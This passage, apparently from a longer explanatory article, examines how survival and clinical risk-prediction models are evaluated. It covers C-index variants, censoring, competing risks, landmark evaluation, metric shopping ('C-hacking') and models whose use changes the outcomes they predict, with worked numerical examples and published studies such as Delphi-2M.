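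### When only the ranking matters

Sometimes a health service needs to rank people by risk. Hartman and Richards criticize the C-index, but they list allocating resources to high-risk people among the uses of survival models. If a hospital has 100 places in a monitoring programme and 1,000 candidates, it can give the places to the 100 with the highest predicted risk, and halving every prediction would not change who is chosen.

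This is a good answer to the objection about rescaling if the number of places is fixed. It doesn't help a hospital decide whether to fund 100 places or 300, because that decision depends on how many people have a risk high enough to justify the cost. It also doesn't cover a model that underestimates risk in only some patients. If a model halves its risk estimates for women but not for men, women will lose places to men at lower risk.

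Even when the number of places is fixed, the C-index includes many comparisons that are irrelevant to the decision. The 1,000 candidates form 499,500 pairs. In 404,550 of them, both people are outside the top 100, and in another 4,950, both are inside it. Changing the order within these pairs, which make up 82% of the total, does not change who gets a place. A more direct measure is the share of all later events that occur among the 100 people selected.

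The people at highest risk may also not be the ones the programme helps most. Suppose it lowers the risk of death from 60% to 58% in very ill patients and from 30% to 20% in moderately ill ones. Giving all 100 places to the very ill would prevent about two deaths, while giving them to the moderately ill would prevent about ten. So even if a model ranks every patient's risk correctly, giving the places to the highest-ranked patients could prevent fewer deaths than giving them to others.

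## Incomplete follow-up, competing events and rival versions of the index

Few studies follow every patient until the event. Lillelund and colleagues cite a 23-year study of prostate cancer in which roughly 68% to 80% of the men did not die of the disease and so counted as censored. Harrell's index drops pairs when censoring hides which patient had the event first. Other versions weight the remaining pairs or compare the two patients differently, and "the C-index" in a paper may refer to any of these versions.

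### One model, two studies

Suppose a model predicts early deaths better than late ones. In 100 pairs of patients, the first death comes within two years, and the model orders 80 of these pairs correctly. In another 100 pairs, the first death comes later, and the model orders 60 correctly. A study that follows everyone until death gives a C-index of 140/200, or 0.70.

A second study has the same kinds of patients, but half of them, chosen at random, leave after two years. All 100 early pairs still count. A late pair counts only if both patients stay, which happens a quarter of the time, so 25 late pairs remain, and the model orders 15 of them correctly. The C-index is now (80 + 15)/125, or 0.76, although neither the model nor the patients' risks have changed.

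### Three kinds of censoring

Censoring in the second study was random, meaning that the patients who left were no different from those who stayed. Random censoring is plausible when patients leave because the study closes or because they move away for reasons unrelated to their health.

Under covariate-dependent censoring, leaving is related to survival, but only through facts that the researchers have recorded. In a cancer study, for example, patients with high-grade tumours may die sooner and also drop out more often. If those who drop out have the same outlook as those who stay with the same grade of tumour, researchers can correct for the difference by taking grade into account. (Statisticians usually call this independent censoring, because leaving is independent of survival once the recorded facts are known.)

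Under dependent censoring, the recorded data don't fully account for the link between leaving the study and the outcome. For example, two patients may have tumours of the same grade, but one stops coming to appointments because she feels much worse. If nobody records her decline, researchers will treat her as having the same outlook as the patient who stayed.

Researchers can't tell from the data whether censoring is dependent, because they would need to know when the censored patients died. They have to judge from what they know about why patients left the study, and can check how much their results change under different assumptions.

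### Uno's weights

In 2011, Uno and colleagues published a version of the index that uses the remaining pairs to represent the lost ones. The calculation has four steps.

1. Estimate G(t), the probability that a patient is still uncensored at time t. The usual method is a Kaplan–Meier curve with the roles reversed, so that leaving the study counts as the event.
2. For each comparable pair, find the value of G at the time of the earlier event.
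3. Give the pair a weight of 1/G². The square is needed because the pair is usable only if both patients are still under observation.
4. Divide the total weight of the concordant pairs by the total weight of all comparable pairs.

If half the patients remain uncensored at the time of the earlier event, the pair's weight is 1/0.5², or 4. In the second study, the 25 late pairs then count as 100, and the 15 that the model ordered correctly count as 60. The index is (80 + 60)/200, or 0.70, the same as with complete follow-up.

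In the earlier example of five patients at risk of a heart attack, patient C left in year 3, when three patients were under observation, so G fell to 2/3. Patients D and E are the only comparable pair whose earlier event came after that. Their weight is 2.25, and the other seven pairs each have a weight of 1. Uno's index is 7.25/9.25, or 0.78, compared with 0.75 for Harrell's.

A single curve for G is correct only if censoring is random. If patients with high-grade tumours leave the study more often, researchers need a separate G for each grade or a Cox model that predicts leaving from the recorded characteristics. Neither method corrects for dependent censoring.

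The weights also grow quickly as patients leave. A pair has a weight of 100 when 10% of patients remain uncensored and 400 when 5% do, so a few late events can dominate the result. Uno's version therefore counts only pairs in which the earlier event comes before a chosen time. *Boosting the discriminatory power of sparse survival models* calls an index with such a limit a truncated C-index. *Deep Kernel Aalen-Johansen Estimator* (2025) similarly stops its evaluation at the 90th percentile of the observed event times, because later results are unstable. However, an index truncated at ten years doesn't measure how well a model orders later deaths.

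In *The C-index Multiverse*, Sierra and colleagues tested the weights in simulations based on real breast cancer patients. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 patients at each level of censoring and compared each estimate with the value they would have obtained with no censoring. With heavy censoring, the weighted index was closer to that value on average than the unweighted indices, but it varied more between datasets. A small study with heavy censoring may therefore do better to report both weighted and unweighted indices. *Leveraging single-cell foundation models for accurate survival outcome prediction* reports both because heavy censoring can bias Harrell's index upwards.

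### Reducing a survival curve to one number

Harrell's and Uno's versions of the index both use a single risk score for each patient. When two patients' predicted survival curves cross, which one ranks as higher risk can depend on how researchers reduce each curve to one number.

An example is the surgical patient from the previous section, who has a 40% risk of dying in year one, and the drug patient, who has a 50% risk of dying in year five. The table assumes the risk is spread evenly within each of those years.

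| Summary of the curve | Surgical patient | Drug patient | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death by year 3 | 40% | 0% | Surgical |
| Risk of death by year 5 | 40% | 50% | Drug |
| Median survival | Undefined | 5 years | Unclear |
| Expected mortality | 2.55 | 0.69 | Surgical |
| Restricted mean survival time | 3.2 years | 4.75 years | Surgical |

Median survival is the time at which the curve falls to 50%, and the surgical patient's curve doesn't fall that far within five years. Expected mortality adds up −ln S(t) over a series of times, here the end of each year. The restricted mean survival time is the average time a patient can expect to live within a fixed period, and it equals the area under the curve over that period.

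Researchers disagree about which reduction to use. In *Avoiding C-hacking when evaluating survival distribution predictions with discrimination measures*, Sonabend, Bender and Vollmer (2022) prefer expected mortality because it requires no assumptions about what happens after the study ends. Sierra and colleagues found it unstable for patients at high risk. As a predicted survival probability approaches zero, −ln S(t) grows without limit, so a fall from 1% to 0.01% adds as much to the sum as a fall from 100% to 1%. Sierra and colleagues recommend the restricted mean, with a period chosen in advance for clinical reasons, but acknowledge that patients and doctors may find it harder to understand than a five-year risk.

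### Antolini's version

Antolini's index, proposed in 2005, needs no such reduction. A comparable pair is concordant if the patient who had the earlier event had the lower predicted survival probability at the time of that event.

If the predicted survival curves never cross, as in a standard Cox model, the same patient in each pair has the lower curve at every time, and Antolini's index agrees with Harrell's apart from ties. The two indices can differ when the curves cross, as they may for random survival forests and many neural networks.

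Suppose a model predicts the surgical and drug patients' survival curves perfectly. The surgical patient dies first in 40 of the 70 comparable pairs, and all 40 are concordant because the surgical curve is the lower one at the time of death. The drug patient dies first in the other 30 pairs. The drug curve is below the surgical curve's 60% only in the last fifth of year five, so about 6 of those 30 pairs are concordant. Antolini's index is therefore 46/70, or 0.66. With the same curves, Harrell's index is 0.43 if researchers rank the patients by five-year risk and 0.57 if they use the restricted mean.

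The usual software doesn't weight Antolini's index for censoring, and the index can't assess a model that produces only a risk score. Sierra and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Rindt and colleagues that an incorrect set of survival curves can have a higher expected value on this index than the true curves.

### Ties

Two patients can have the same predicted risk, especially if the model is a points score with few possible values. Suppose a model orders 50 of 100 comparable pairs correctly and 20 incorrectly, and predicts the same risk for both patients in the other 30. If each tie counts as half correct, the C-index is 0.65. If the software leaves the ties out, it is 50/70, or 0.71. If ties count as incorrect, as in Antolini's original version, it is 0.50.

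Times can tie too. If one patient dies on day 100 and another leaves the study that day, most software treats the second patient as having lived longer and counts the pair. The R package survC1 leaves such pairs out. The SurvMetrics package even counts pairs in which both patients die on the same day.

These rules made little difference in the breast cancer data that Sierra and colleagues analysed, where only about 0.01% of pairs had tied times. Even after they rounded all survival times to whole months, the indices changed by less than 0.003. Ties matter more for a score with only a few possible values.

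### Different winners on the same data

Sierra and colleagues compared a Cox model, a random survival forest and three neural networks on METABRIC, a public dataset of patients with breast cancer. They used data from 1,937 patients, of whom 1,125 had died. The table shows the results from two software packages, pec and pycox. For pec, they used Uno's weights, counted events in the first ten years and ranked patients by restricted mean survival time. The pycox results use Antolini's original index.

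| Model | pec | pycox |
|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 0.635 | 0.632 |
| Random survival forest | 0.640 | 0.659 |
| Cox-Time | 0.641 | 0.649 |
| DeepSurv | 0.640 | 0.634 |
| DeepHit | 0.591 | 0.660 |

DeepHit ranked last of the five models with pec (95% confidence interval 0.568 to 0.616) and first with pycox (0.639 to 0.689), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A likely reason is that DeepHit's training rewards the same kind of ordering that Antolini's index measures. DeepHit also predicted similar survival curves for different patients, which Sierra and colleagues see as a sign of poor calibration. The other four models scored within 0.007 of each other with pec, which is far too little to choose between them.

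Most of the disagreement here comes from differences in how packages define the index and summarize the curve. When Sierra and colleagues kept both fixed and stopped at ten years, most packages gave similar results, with or without weights. Without the time limit, scikit-survival's weighted index had especially wide confidence intervals, because it estimates G from the patients used to train the model rather than those used to test it.

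The package pysurvival can hide a serious error because it reports the larger of the C-index and 1 minus the C-index. A model that orders 70% of pairs wrongly therefore appears to have a C-index of 0.70.

### C-hacking

Because the index has so many versions, researchers can choose the one that favours their model. Sonabend and colleagues define C-hacking as "an inappropriate comparison of survival models with measures of concordance", whether deliberate or accidental. The three types they describe are calculating several indices and reporting only the most favourable, reporting different indices under the single name "C-index", and turning survival curves into risk scores without explaining or justifying the method.

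To illustrate the problem, a Cox model and a random survival forest were trained on two thirds of a dataset of 300 rats and tested on the rest.

| Calculation | Cox model | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Antolini's index | 0.852 | 0.757 |
| Harrell's index, expected mortality | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| Harrell's index, risk at a randomly chosen time | 0.859 | 0.851 |
| Harrell's index, risk at the forest's best time | 0.859 | 0.897 |
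| Harrell's index, mean survival from incomplete curves | 0.141 | 0.104 |

The Cox model does better on the first and third lines, and the forest on the second and fourth. With only about 100 rats in the test set, these small differences are weak evidence about which model is better, but a researcher could still present either as the better one.

The values in the last line are so low because the calculation almost exactly reverses the order of the rats. A low-risk rat's curve has hardly fallen by the end of the study, so software that calculates a mean from only the part of the curve that has fallen gives that rat a very short survival time. The Cox model's 0.141 is 1 minus 0.859, so software that reports the larger of the two would have hidden the mistake.

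Sonabend and colleagues recommend choosing the index and the reduction before the experiment, and reporting both choices. If any model produces only a risk score, they advise against Antolini's index and suggest using one such as Uno's for all the models.

### A survey of 92 papers

Lillelund and colleagues argue that researchers too often use the C-index to support claims it can't test. They surveyed 92 papers from 2023 to 2025 that evaluated survival models, and checked whether each paper's measures fit its stated aim and whether its authors stated, justified or corrected for their assumptions about censoring.

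By their assessment, 26 of the 92 papers met both conditions, 32 met one and 34 met neither, so 72% failed at least one. Harrell's index appeared in 62 papers, Antolini's in 13 and Uno's in 7. Only 9 reported D-calibration. One of the papers that met only one condition described MOTOR, a model trained on the records of 55 million patients to predict when events such as new diagnoses will occur. The paper's authors measured discrimination and calibration but not how far the predicted times were from the real ones.

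The 72% is a rough figure, partly because it combines serious mismatches with smaller omissions. Many of the 32 papers used a C-index to assess ranking, which Lillelund and colleagues consider appropriate, but didn't address censoring. The grading also isn't fully consistent. One paper passed with only an uncorrected Harrell's index, while others that used the same index for the same purpose received partial marks. In the main text, Lillelund and colleagues criticize a paper by Zisser and Aran for using only Harrell's index, but their appendix lists that paper as also measuring errors in the predicted times. Lillelund or his co-author Qi was first author of nine of the 92 papers, seven of which passed. Without those nine, the share falling short would be 77%. The sample is also weighted towards machine learning, so the 72% may not hold for medical statistics in general.

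### The Brier score with censored patients

Lillelund and colleagues also ran a simulation, in which they measured prediction error with the integrated Brier score, the average of the Brier score over a chosen period. Lower is still better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

If a patient leaves before one of those dates, the outcome on that date is unknown, so researchers give extra weight to other patients. For a date t and N patients, the weighted score is

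BS(t) = (1/N) × Σ [S(t)² × I(event by t) / G(event time) + (1 − S(t))² × I(followed beyond t) / G(t)]

Here S(t) is a patient's predicted probability of remaining free of the event at t, and I(...) is 1 or 0, as in the formula for Harrell's index. The weight is 1/G rather than 1/G² because each term concerns one patient, not a pair.

Suppose a model gives each of three patients an 80% chance of surviving five years. In the study, 80% of patients are still uncensored at year three and 50% at year five. A patient who dies in year three contributes 0.8²/0.8, or 0.80. A patient still under observation after five years contributes 0.2²/0.5, or 0.08. A patient who left the study in year two contributes nothing.

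If censoring is random, the integrated Brier score is a proper scoring rule for survival curves, but it is harder to interpret than a C-index. Lillelund and colleagues rank it sixth of seven measures for ease of interpretation, and Harrell's index second.

### How dependent censoring affects a model and its scores

For each of 100 random seeds, Lillelund and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients with ten characteristics, fitted a Cox model and tested it on patients it hadn't seen. They varied only the censoring. To make the censoring dependent, they linked each patient's event and censoring times beyond what the ten characteristics explained, and measured the strength of the link with Kendall's tau. Because they had generated the data, they knew every true event time and could calculate the model's true scores.

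| Censoring | Share censored | True concordance | True integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74% | 0.634 | 0.090 |
| Covariate-dependent | 68% | 0.634 | 0.084 |
| Dependent, tau 0.25 | 70% | 0.628 | 0.132 |
| Dependent, tau 0.50 | 72% | 0.618 | 0.199 |
| Dependent, tau 0.75 | 75% | 0.609 | 0.245 |

With the strongest dependence, the model still ordered patients almost as well as before, but its probabilities were on average about as inaccurate as predicting 50% for everyone. The Cox model assumes that patients who leave have the same outlook as similar patients who stay. In the simulation, those who left tended to be closer to their event, so the model probably overestimated survival. The Brier score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.157 in the last row.

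In a real study, researchers would have only the censored data. Lillelund and colleagues calculated Harrell's and Uno's indices and the Brier score, with and without weights, from such data and compared them with the true values. Harrell's index and the unweighted Brier score were wrong even under random censoring. The errors grew as censoring departed from the measures' assumptions, and some scores improved as the model got worse. The weights didn't prevent this because they came from a single Kaplan–Meier curve, which assumes random censoring.

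Lillelund and colleagues replaced that curve with an estimate that allows event and censoring times to be linked. Their estimate recovers the true errors better in experiments, but researchers have to assume the form of the link and usually can't check that assumption.

### Two defences of current practice

One defence is that a paper introducing a general method isn't written for a particular clinical use, so a general measure of ranking is reasonable. Improvements in the C-index also often accompany improvements in other measures. Lillelund and colleagues reply that good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities or times, especially when a model is trained only to rank. They want such papers to report at least one measure each of discrimination, prediction error and calibration. DeepHit's results on the breast cancer data support this, since a reader who saw only Antolini's index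 would have chosen a model that is probably poorly calibrated.

The other defence is that familiar measures allow comparison with earlier work, and that any bias from censoring affects all models tested on the same data equally. Lillelund and colleagues answer that the bias may differ between models, particularly if one is designed for dependent censoring and the measure assumes independent censoring. They add that if no unbiased measure exists, researchers should make weaker claims.

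Their simulation can't settle this dispute because it used only one type of model, and the bias can differ between models even under random censoring. The model in the opening example ordered 80 of 100 early pairs and 60 of 100 late pairs correctly. Suppose a rival orders 65 early pairs and 80 late pairs correctly. With complete follow-up, the rival has the higher C-index, 0.725 compared with 0.70. When half the patients leave after two years, its C-index is (65 + 20)/125, or 0.68, which is lower than the first model's 0.76. Uno's weights would restore the correct order. The defence is more convincing for two models with similar strengths, because their biases are likely to be similar too.

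### Death from another cause

In a study of cancer deaths, a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer have the event, unlike one who leaves the study early. Researchers often treat deaths from other causes as censoring anyway, which makes the risk of the event look too high.

Suppose a study follows 1,000 elderly people with cancer. In the first five years, 400 die of other causes. In the next five, 120 of the remaining 600 die of cancer and nobody else dies. The ten-year risk of dying of cancer is 120/1,000, or 12%. A Kaplan–Meier curve that treats the 400 other deaths as censoring gives a risk of 120/600, or 20%, which estimates what the risk would be if people could die only of cancer. If doctors offered treatment above a risk of 15%, they would use the 20% figure to treat people whose actual risk is below the threshold.

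The correct quantity is the cumulative incidence, the probability of having the event of interest by a given time and before any competing event. The Aalen–Johansen estimator calculates it by multiplying the rate of cancer death among people still alive by the share of people still alive. Here that is 20% × 60%, or 12%.

Cumulative incidence can also mislead. Suppose a new drug has no effect on the cancer but raises the number of early deaths from other causes from 400 to 600. If 20% of the 400 survivors still die of cancer, the cumulative incidence falls to 8%. The drug appears to prevent cancer deaths only because it causes more patients to die of something else first. Researchers therefore need to report the competing event as well as the event of interest. Sierra, McLean and colleagues make the same argument in *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks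 survival models* (2026), using a hypothetical cancer therapy that raises the risk of cardiovascular death.

They report that developers of risk models largely ignore competing events. These events can be more common than the event of interest, as in their sample of 50,000 breast cancer patients from a US registry, where 12% had the event of interest and 21% had a competing event. If competing events are more common in one group of patients than another, ignoring them can also make a model less accurate for that group.

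The widely used kidney failure risk equation doesn't account for the chance that a patient will die before their kidneys fail. *Using the kidney failure risk equation to predict end-stage kidney disease* therefore compared observed risks from the Kaplan–Meier and Aalen–Johansen methods when testing the equation in patients of South Asian ethnicity.

### Concordance when events compete

Wolbers, Blanche and colleagues (2014), in *Concordance for prognostic models with competing risks*, define an index that treats a patient who has a competing event as never having the event of interest:

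C = P(risk of i > risk of j | i has the event of interest, and j has it later or has a competing event)

They justify this by imagining a treatment that prevents deaths from the disease of interest but no others. A patient who would soon die of the disease needs the treatment more than one who would die of the disease later, and much more than one who would die of something else.

Suppose a model gives three people the following risks of dying of cancer.

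| Patient | Outcome | Predicted risk of cancer death |
|---|---|---|
| P | Dies of cancer in year 4 | 0.3 |
| Q | Dies of a heart attack in year 2 | 0.5 |
| R | Alive after 10 years | 0.1 |

If researchers treat Q's death as censoring, only P and R are comparable. The model ordered them correctly, so Harrell's index is 1. The definition used by Wolbers and colleagues makes P and Q comparable too. P died of cancer and Q didn't, but the model gave Q the higher risk, so the index is 1/2. Censoring can therefore make a model that wrongly gives frail patients a high risk of cancer death seem better than it is. Wolbers and colleagues found that, to have a high index, a marker should predict the event of interest strongly and the competing event weakly or, better still, in the opposite direction. Age often doesn't do this because it raises the risk of many kinds of death.

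Their definition is less suitable if a treatment affects both kinds of event, because Q might need it as much as P does. In that case, Wolbers and colleagues suggest comparing P only with people who have had neither event by year 4, which leaves P and R as the only pair.

Censoring biases the simple version of their index just as it biases Harrell's. They correct this bias with weights like Uno's, but the two patients in a pair like P and Q need to be observed until different times. If 50% of patients are still uncensored when P dies and 80% when Q dies, the pair's weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.8), or 2.5.

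Values from the two definitions aren't directly comparable. *Comparison of Methods for Renal Risk Prediction*, a study of patients with type 2 diabetes, assessed its competing-risks models with the version for competing events and its other models with Harrell's index. A difference in value between a competing-risks model and one of the others could therefore come from the indices as well as the models.

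The Brier score also has a version for competing events. It compares the predicted probability that one type of event will happen by a given date with whether it has happened by then. A patient who has already died of something else counts as not having had the event, rather than as censored. *The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026), a comparison of models for competing events, prioritizes the integrated Brier score because the C-index ignores the size of the predicted risks. It also reports the C-index at several time horizons because the order of the patients may change over time.

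## Models that update their predictions over time

A hospital monitoring system may recalculate a patient's risk every hour, using all the measurements recorded so far. One patient can therefore have dozens of predictions. A C-index calculated from the first prediction doesn't measure how good the later ones are.

Suppose a longitudinal model estimates four patients' risk of a stroke at the start of a study and again at year 2.

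| Patient | Outcome | Risk at the start | Risk at year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stroke at year 1 | 0.9 | None |
| B | Stroke at year 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | Stroke at year 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | No stroke by year 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

All six pairs are comparable. The starting risks put four of them in the right order, for a C-index of 0.67, but three of those four pairs include patient A. By year 2, A has already had a stroke, and the doctor is concerned with B, C and D. Among these three patients, the starting risks order only C and D correctly, for a C-index of 0.33. The updated risks order all three pairs correctly, for a C-index of 1.

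### Landmark times

The calculation at year 2 is a landmark evaluation. Researchers choose a landmark time L and a window of length w, and keep only the patients who are still under observation and free of the event at L. The model predicts each patient's risk from data recorded up to L:

P(event by L + w | no event by L, history up to L)

Researchers then compare these risks with what happens between L and L + w. In the example, L is two years and w is three. To find out whether updating helps, they compare old and new predictions for the same patients over the same window, as with 0.33 and 1 above.

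A result measured at a landmark time applies only to patients who reach that time. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of intensive care patients 24 hours after admission. Of 236,906 stays, 178,506 were still in progress at that point, so the results don't cover patients who died or left intensive care in the first 24 hours.

The AUROC also depends on the length of the window. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) predicted complications from series of blood tests. For cardiovascular disease, the AUROC was 0.79 with a window of 10 days and 0.68 with a window of two years.

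Calibration also needs checking at each landmark. *ICare-DT* (2026) describes an intensive care model that predicted at hour 48 whether patients would die in the unit within the next two days. Its AUROC was 0.80, but its average predicted risk was 0.23%, while 2.6% of the patients died. Part of this gap arises because the model is designed to count a death only if it happens before a particular vital sign crosses a danger threshold.

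### Comparing hazards at each event

A landmark evaluation gives a separate result for each landmark, whereas Gandy and Matcham propose a single concordance index for the whole study. When one patient in a pair has the event, their index compares the two patients' predicted hazards at that moment. Antolini's index instead compares their predicted survival probabilities, which depend on all the risk accumulated since the start.

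The difference is large for the surgical and drug patients from the two previous sections. The surgical patient's risk of death is all in year one, and the drug patient's is all in year five. Whichever patient dies first has the higher hazard at the time of death. A model that predicts both curves perfectly therefore scores 1 on the hazard-based index, compared with 0.66 on Antolini's.

Gandy and Matcham call a concordance index proper if no other risk score would give a higher value in the long run. They prove that an index is proper exactly when its score ranks the two patients in each comparable pair in the same order as their true hazards at the time of the first event. This is because, when one of two patients has the event, it is more likely to be the one with the higher hazard at that moment. The proof assumes that event times are continuous, that follow-up has a fixed limit, and that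 censoring is independent of the event time given the patients' recorded characteristics. A second proof covers times recorded in whole steps, such as months, provided that pairs with tied times count as comparable.

Gandy and Matcham simulated 2,000 people in two groups, one with a constant hazard and one whose hazard started lower and later rose above it. Across 100 simulated datasets, Antolini's index averaged 0.53 for the true model and 0.57 for two wrong ones, and it never ranked the true model first. The hazard-based index ranked the true model first or joint first 98 times. But it gave the same score to a model that made one group's hazard ten times too high after the crossing, because the two hazards were still in the right order. The simulation was designed to show that the other indices can rank a wrong model above the true one, so it doesn't show how often they do.

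A proper index of this kind therefore can't replace a calibration check. It also measures how well the model identifies who is at highest risk at a given moment. The AUROC for a five-year window, which Blanche and colleagues recommend, is more relevant to a decision about the next five years.

### Pooling predictions from different times

Researchers sometimes pool all of a model's predictions and calculate a single AUROC. Suppose an intensive care model predicts each day whether a patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. Of 1,000 patients on their first day, 200 deteriorate, and of 1,000 patients on their fifth day, 20 do. A model that uses only the day assigns every patient a risk of 20% on day one and 2% on day five. Its AUROC is 0.5 on each day, but 0.73 when the predictions are pooled.

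Comparing patients on different days of their stay can be useful, because a nurse deciding whom to check first may have both new and longer-staying patients on the ward. But the nurse already knows who arrived today, so a separate AUROC for each day of stay shows what the model adds to that knowledge.

Pooling also makes the sample look larger than it is, as counting each repeated ECG reading as a separate patient would have done in Akar and colleagues' study. Researchers can avoid this by resampling whole patients rather than single predictions.

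### Sicker patients have more measurements

Suppose a model makes a new prediction after every blood test. Of 1,000 patients, 100 will deteriorate and have 12 tests each, while the other 900 have four each. Patients who will deteriorate then account for 1,200 of the 4,800 predictions, or 25%, although they are only 10% of the patients. If a positive prediction has an LR+ of 5, a pretest probability of 25% gives a 63% chance of deterioration. For a patient chosen at a fixed landmark, the pretest probability is 10% and the chance after a positive prediction is 36%.

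The decision to measure something can also be informative, whatever the result. Nie, Chang and colleagues note in *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN* (2026) that staff may measure unstable patients more often and that a missing value doesn't mean a normal one. If doctors order a lactate test for 80% of patients who will deteriorate and 10% of the others, the order alone has a likelihood ratio of 8.

Some developers give this information to the model deliberately. The model in *TRACER* (Ries and Seth, 2025) receives a marker for each missing value and the time since the last measurement. This can improve predictions as long as the staff's habits stay the same. A model that relies on these inputs may fail in another hospital, or in the same hospital once doctors start ordering tests in response to its predictions.

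Lübberstedt and colleagues tried to limit the problem instead. They used only 39 routine blood tests, averaged repeat results from the same day, and for most complications took at most ten sequences of results from each patient.

### Diagnoses that doctors already suspect

A doctor who suspects pancreatic cancer may record abdominal pain and order a scan. A model that uses these entries can predict the cancer a week before the diagnosis appears in the record, and the prediction will count as a success even though the doctor was already looking for the cancer.

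Researchers should at least remove patients whose records already contain the diagnosis, as Lübberstedt and colleagues did. Lyu and colleagues dated the diagnosis codes for each hospital stay to the time of discharge, so their model couldn't use them earlier. Neither step removes signs that clinicians already suspected the diagnosis.

A gap between the last data the model receives and the start of the prediction window offers more protection. With a one-year gap, most investigations already under way will finish before the window opens. But the evaluation then no longer measures whether the model can detect a disease shortly before doctors do. A long gap is also impossible in intensive care, where a useful warning may come only hours ahead.

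### Treatment that prevents the predicted event

A correct prediction can look wrong when treatment prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, the flagged patients have a 50% risk of a heart attack, and the other 900 have a 5% risk. Doctors then start treating the flagged patients, which lowers those patients' risk to 10%.

| | Before treatment | After treatment |
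|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks among the 100 flagged | 50 | 10 |
| Heart attacks among the 900 others | 45 | 45 |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| LR+ of the flag | 9.5 | 1.9 |

The model has helped to prevent 40 heart attacks, but its AUROC is now close to chance and its predicted risk of 50% looks five times too high. If the developers retrained it on the new data, it would predict a risk of 10% for these patients. Doctors might then stop treating them, and 40 more of them would have heart attacks.

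The reverse can also happen. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they are expected to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

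Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow-growing group still survive, but only 20 of the fast-growing group do. Twenty more patients die, and the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

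van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than before. They analyse a simple case with one yes-or-no characteristic, one treatment, and a previous policy of treating either everyone or nobody. In this case, the meaning of a change in AUROC depends on the previous policy and on who now gets the treatment.

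| Who gets the treatment now | Previous policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

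The heart attack example belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy example in the last. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. A high AUROC in earlier data, including data from other hospitals, does not rule out this kind of harm.

They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors use it to choose treatments, its use has not changed the predicted outcome in any group, because the observed risk matches the same prediction both times. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes too far. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy only from patients who didn't benefit from it, survival would be unchanged and the model would remain calibrated, but those patients would have avoided the side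 effects.

The table's rules may not hold when doctors already treated some patients and not others, as is usual. But the simple case shows that monitoring a model's AUROC can't establish whether the model is helping. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives some care providers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other providers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts the model is weaker evidence, since other things may have changed at the same time.

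Another idea is to add a treatment to a patient's record and see how the prediction changes. This can mislead because doctors give treatments to people who need them. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* that models trained on records of ordinary care can confuse the course of a disease with the behaviour of clinicians. For example, a model may predict lower blood pressure after a drug that raises it, because patients who receive the drug already have low blood pressure.

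Lyu and colleagues tested their model for this error. The model reproduced the side effects of drugs, and adding an inert drug barely changed its forecasts. But for the measurements that a treatment is meant to correct, adding the opposite treatment changed the forecast in the same way as adding the right one. The model's average AUROC across 19 tasks was 0.84, as good as the best of 144 conventional configurations. Its good discrimination therefore did not indicate whether it could compare treatments.

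### Delphi-2M

Delphi-2M predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, and of death, from a person's earlier diagnoses, age, sex, weight, smoking and drinking. It updates these predictions when a new diagnosis enters the person's record. The model uses a modified version of the design behind GPT language models. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and described it in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025).

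Shmatko and colleagues measured discrimination between people of the same sex in the same five-year age bracket, then averaged the results. This removes most of the easy pairs that probably raised SleepFM's scores. The average AUROC was 0.76 for participants left out of the training data, and 0.70 when the model received only information from at least ten years before the diagnosis. The model's predicted rates closely matched the observed rates within age brackets.

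In a stricter test with a one-year gap, the model used records up to the middle of 2020 to predict diagnoses between July 2021 and July 2022, with an average AUROC of 0.69. Many of the people tested were in the training data, although their later diagnoses were not. The unchanged model had an average AUROC of 0.67 on the records of 1.93 million Danes, none of whom were in the training data. This small drop is good evidence that much of what the model learned applies outside Britain, especially since the Danish records had no information on weight, smoking or drinking.

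Some of the patterns Delphi-2M learned come from how UK Biobank collected its data. Hospital records were missing for some participants, and 93% of septicaemia diagnoses came from hospitals. Delphi-2M predicted a rate of septicaemia eight times as high for people with any other hospital record as for people with none. Some of the people with records were sicker, but some of those without may have had missing data. Delphi-2M's predicted death rates are also unreliable for the general population, because people had to be alive to join the study, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70.

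Delphi-2M matched common risk scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia. For diabetes, it did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months.

### Blood tests during cancer treatment

Lübberstedt and colleagues trained a model on 2.8 million blood test results from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer. The model predicted which of 162 complications would appear within two years. They compared it with logistic regression and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, neither of which processes the results as a sequence.

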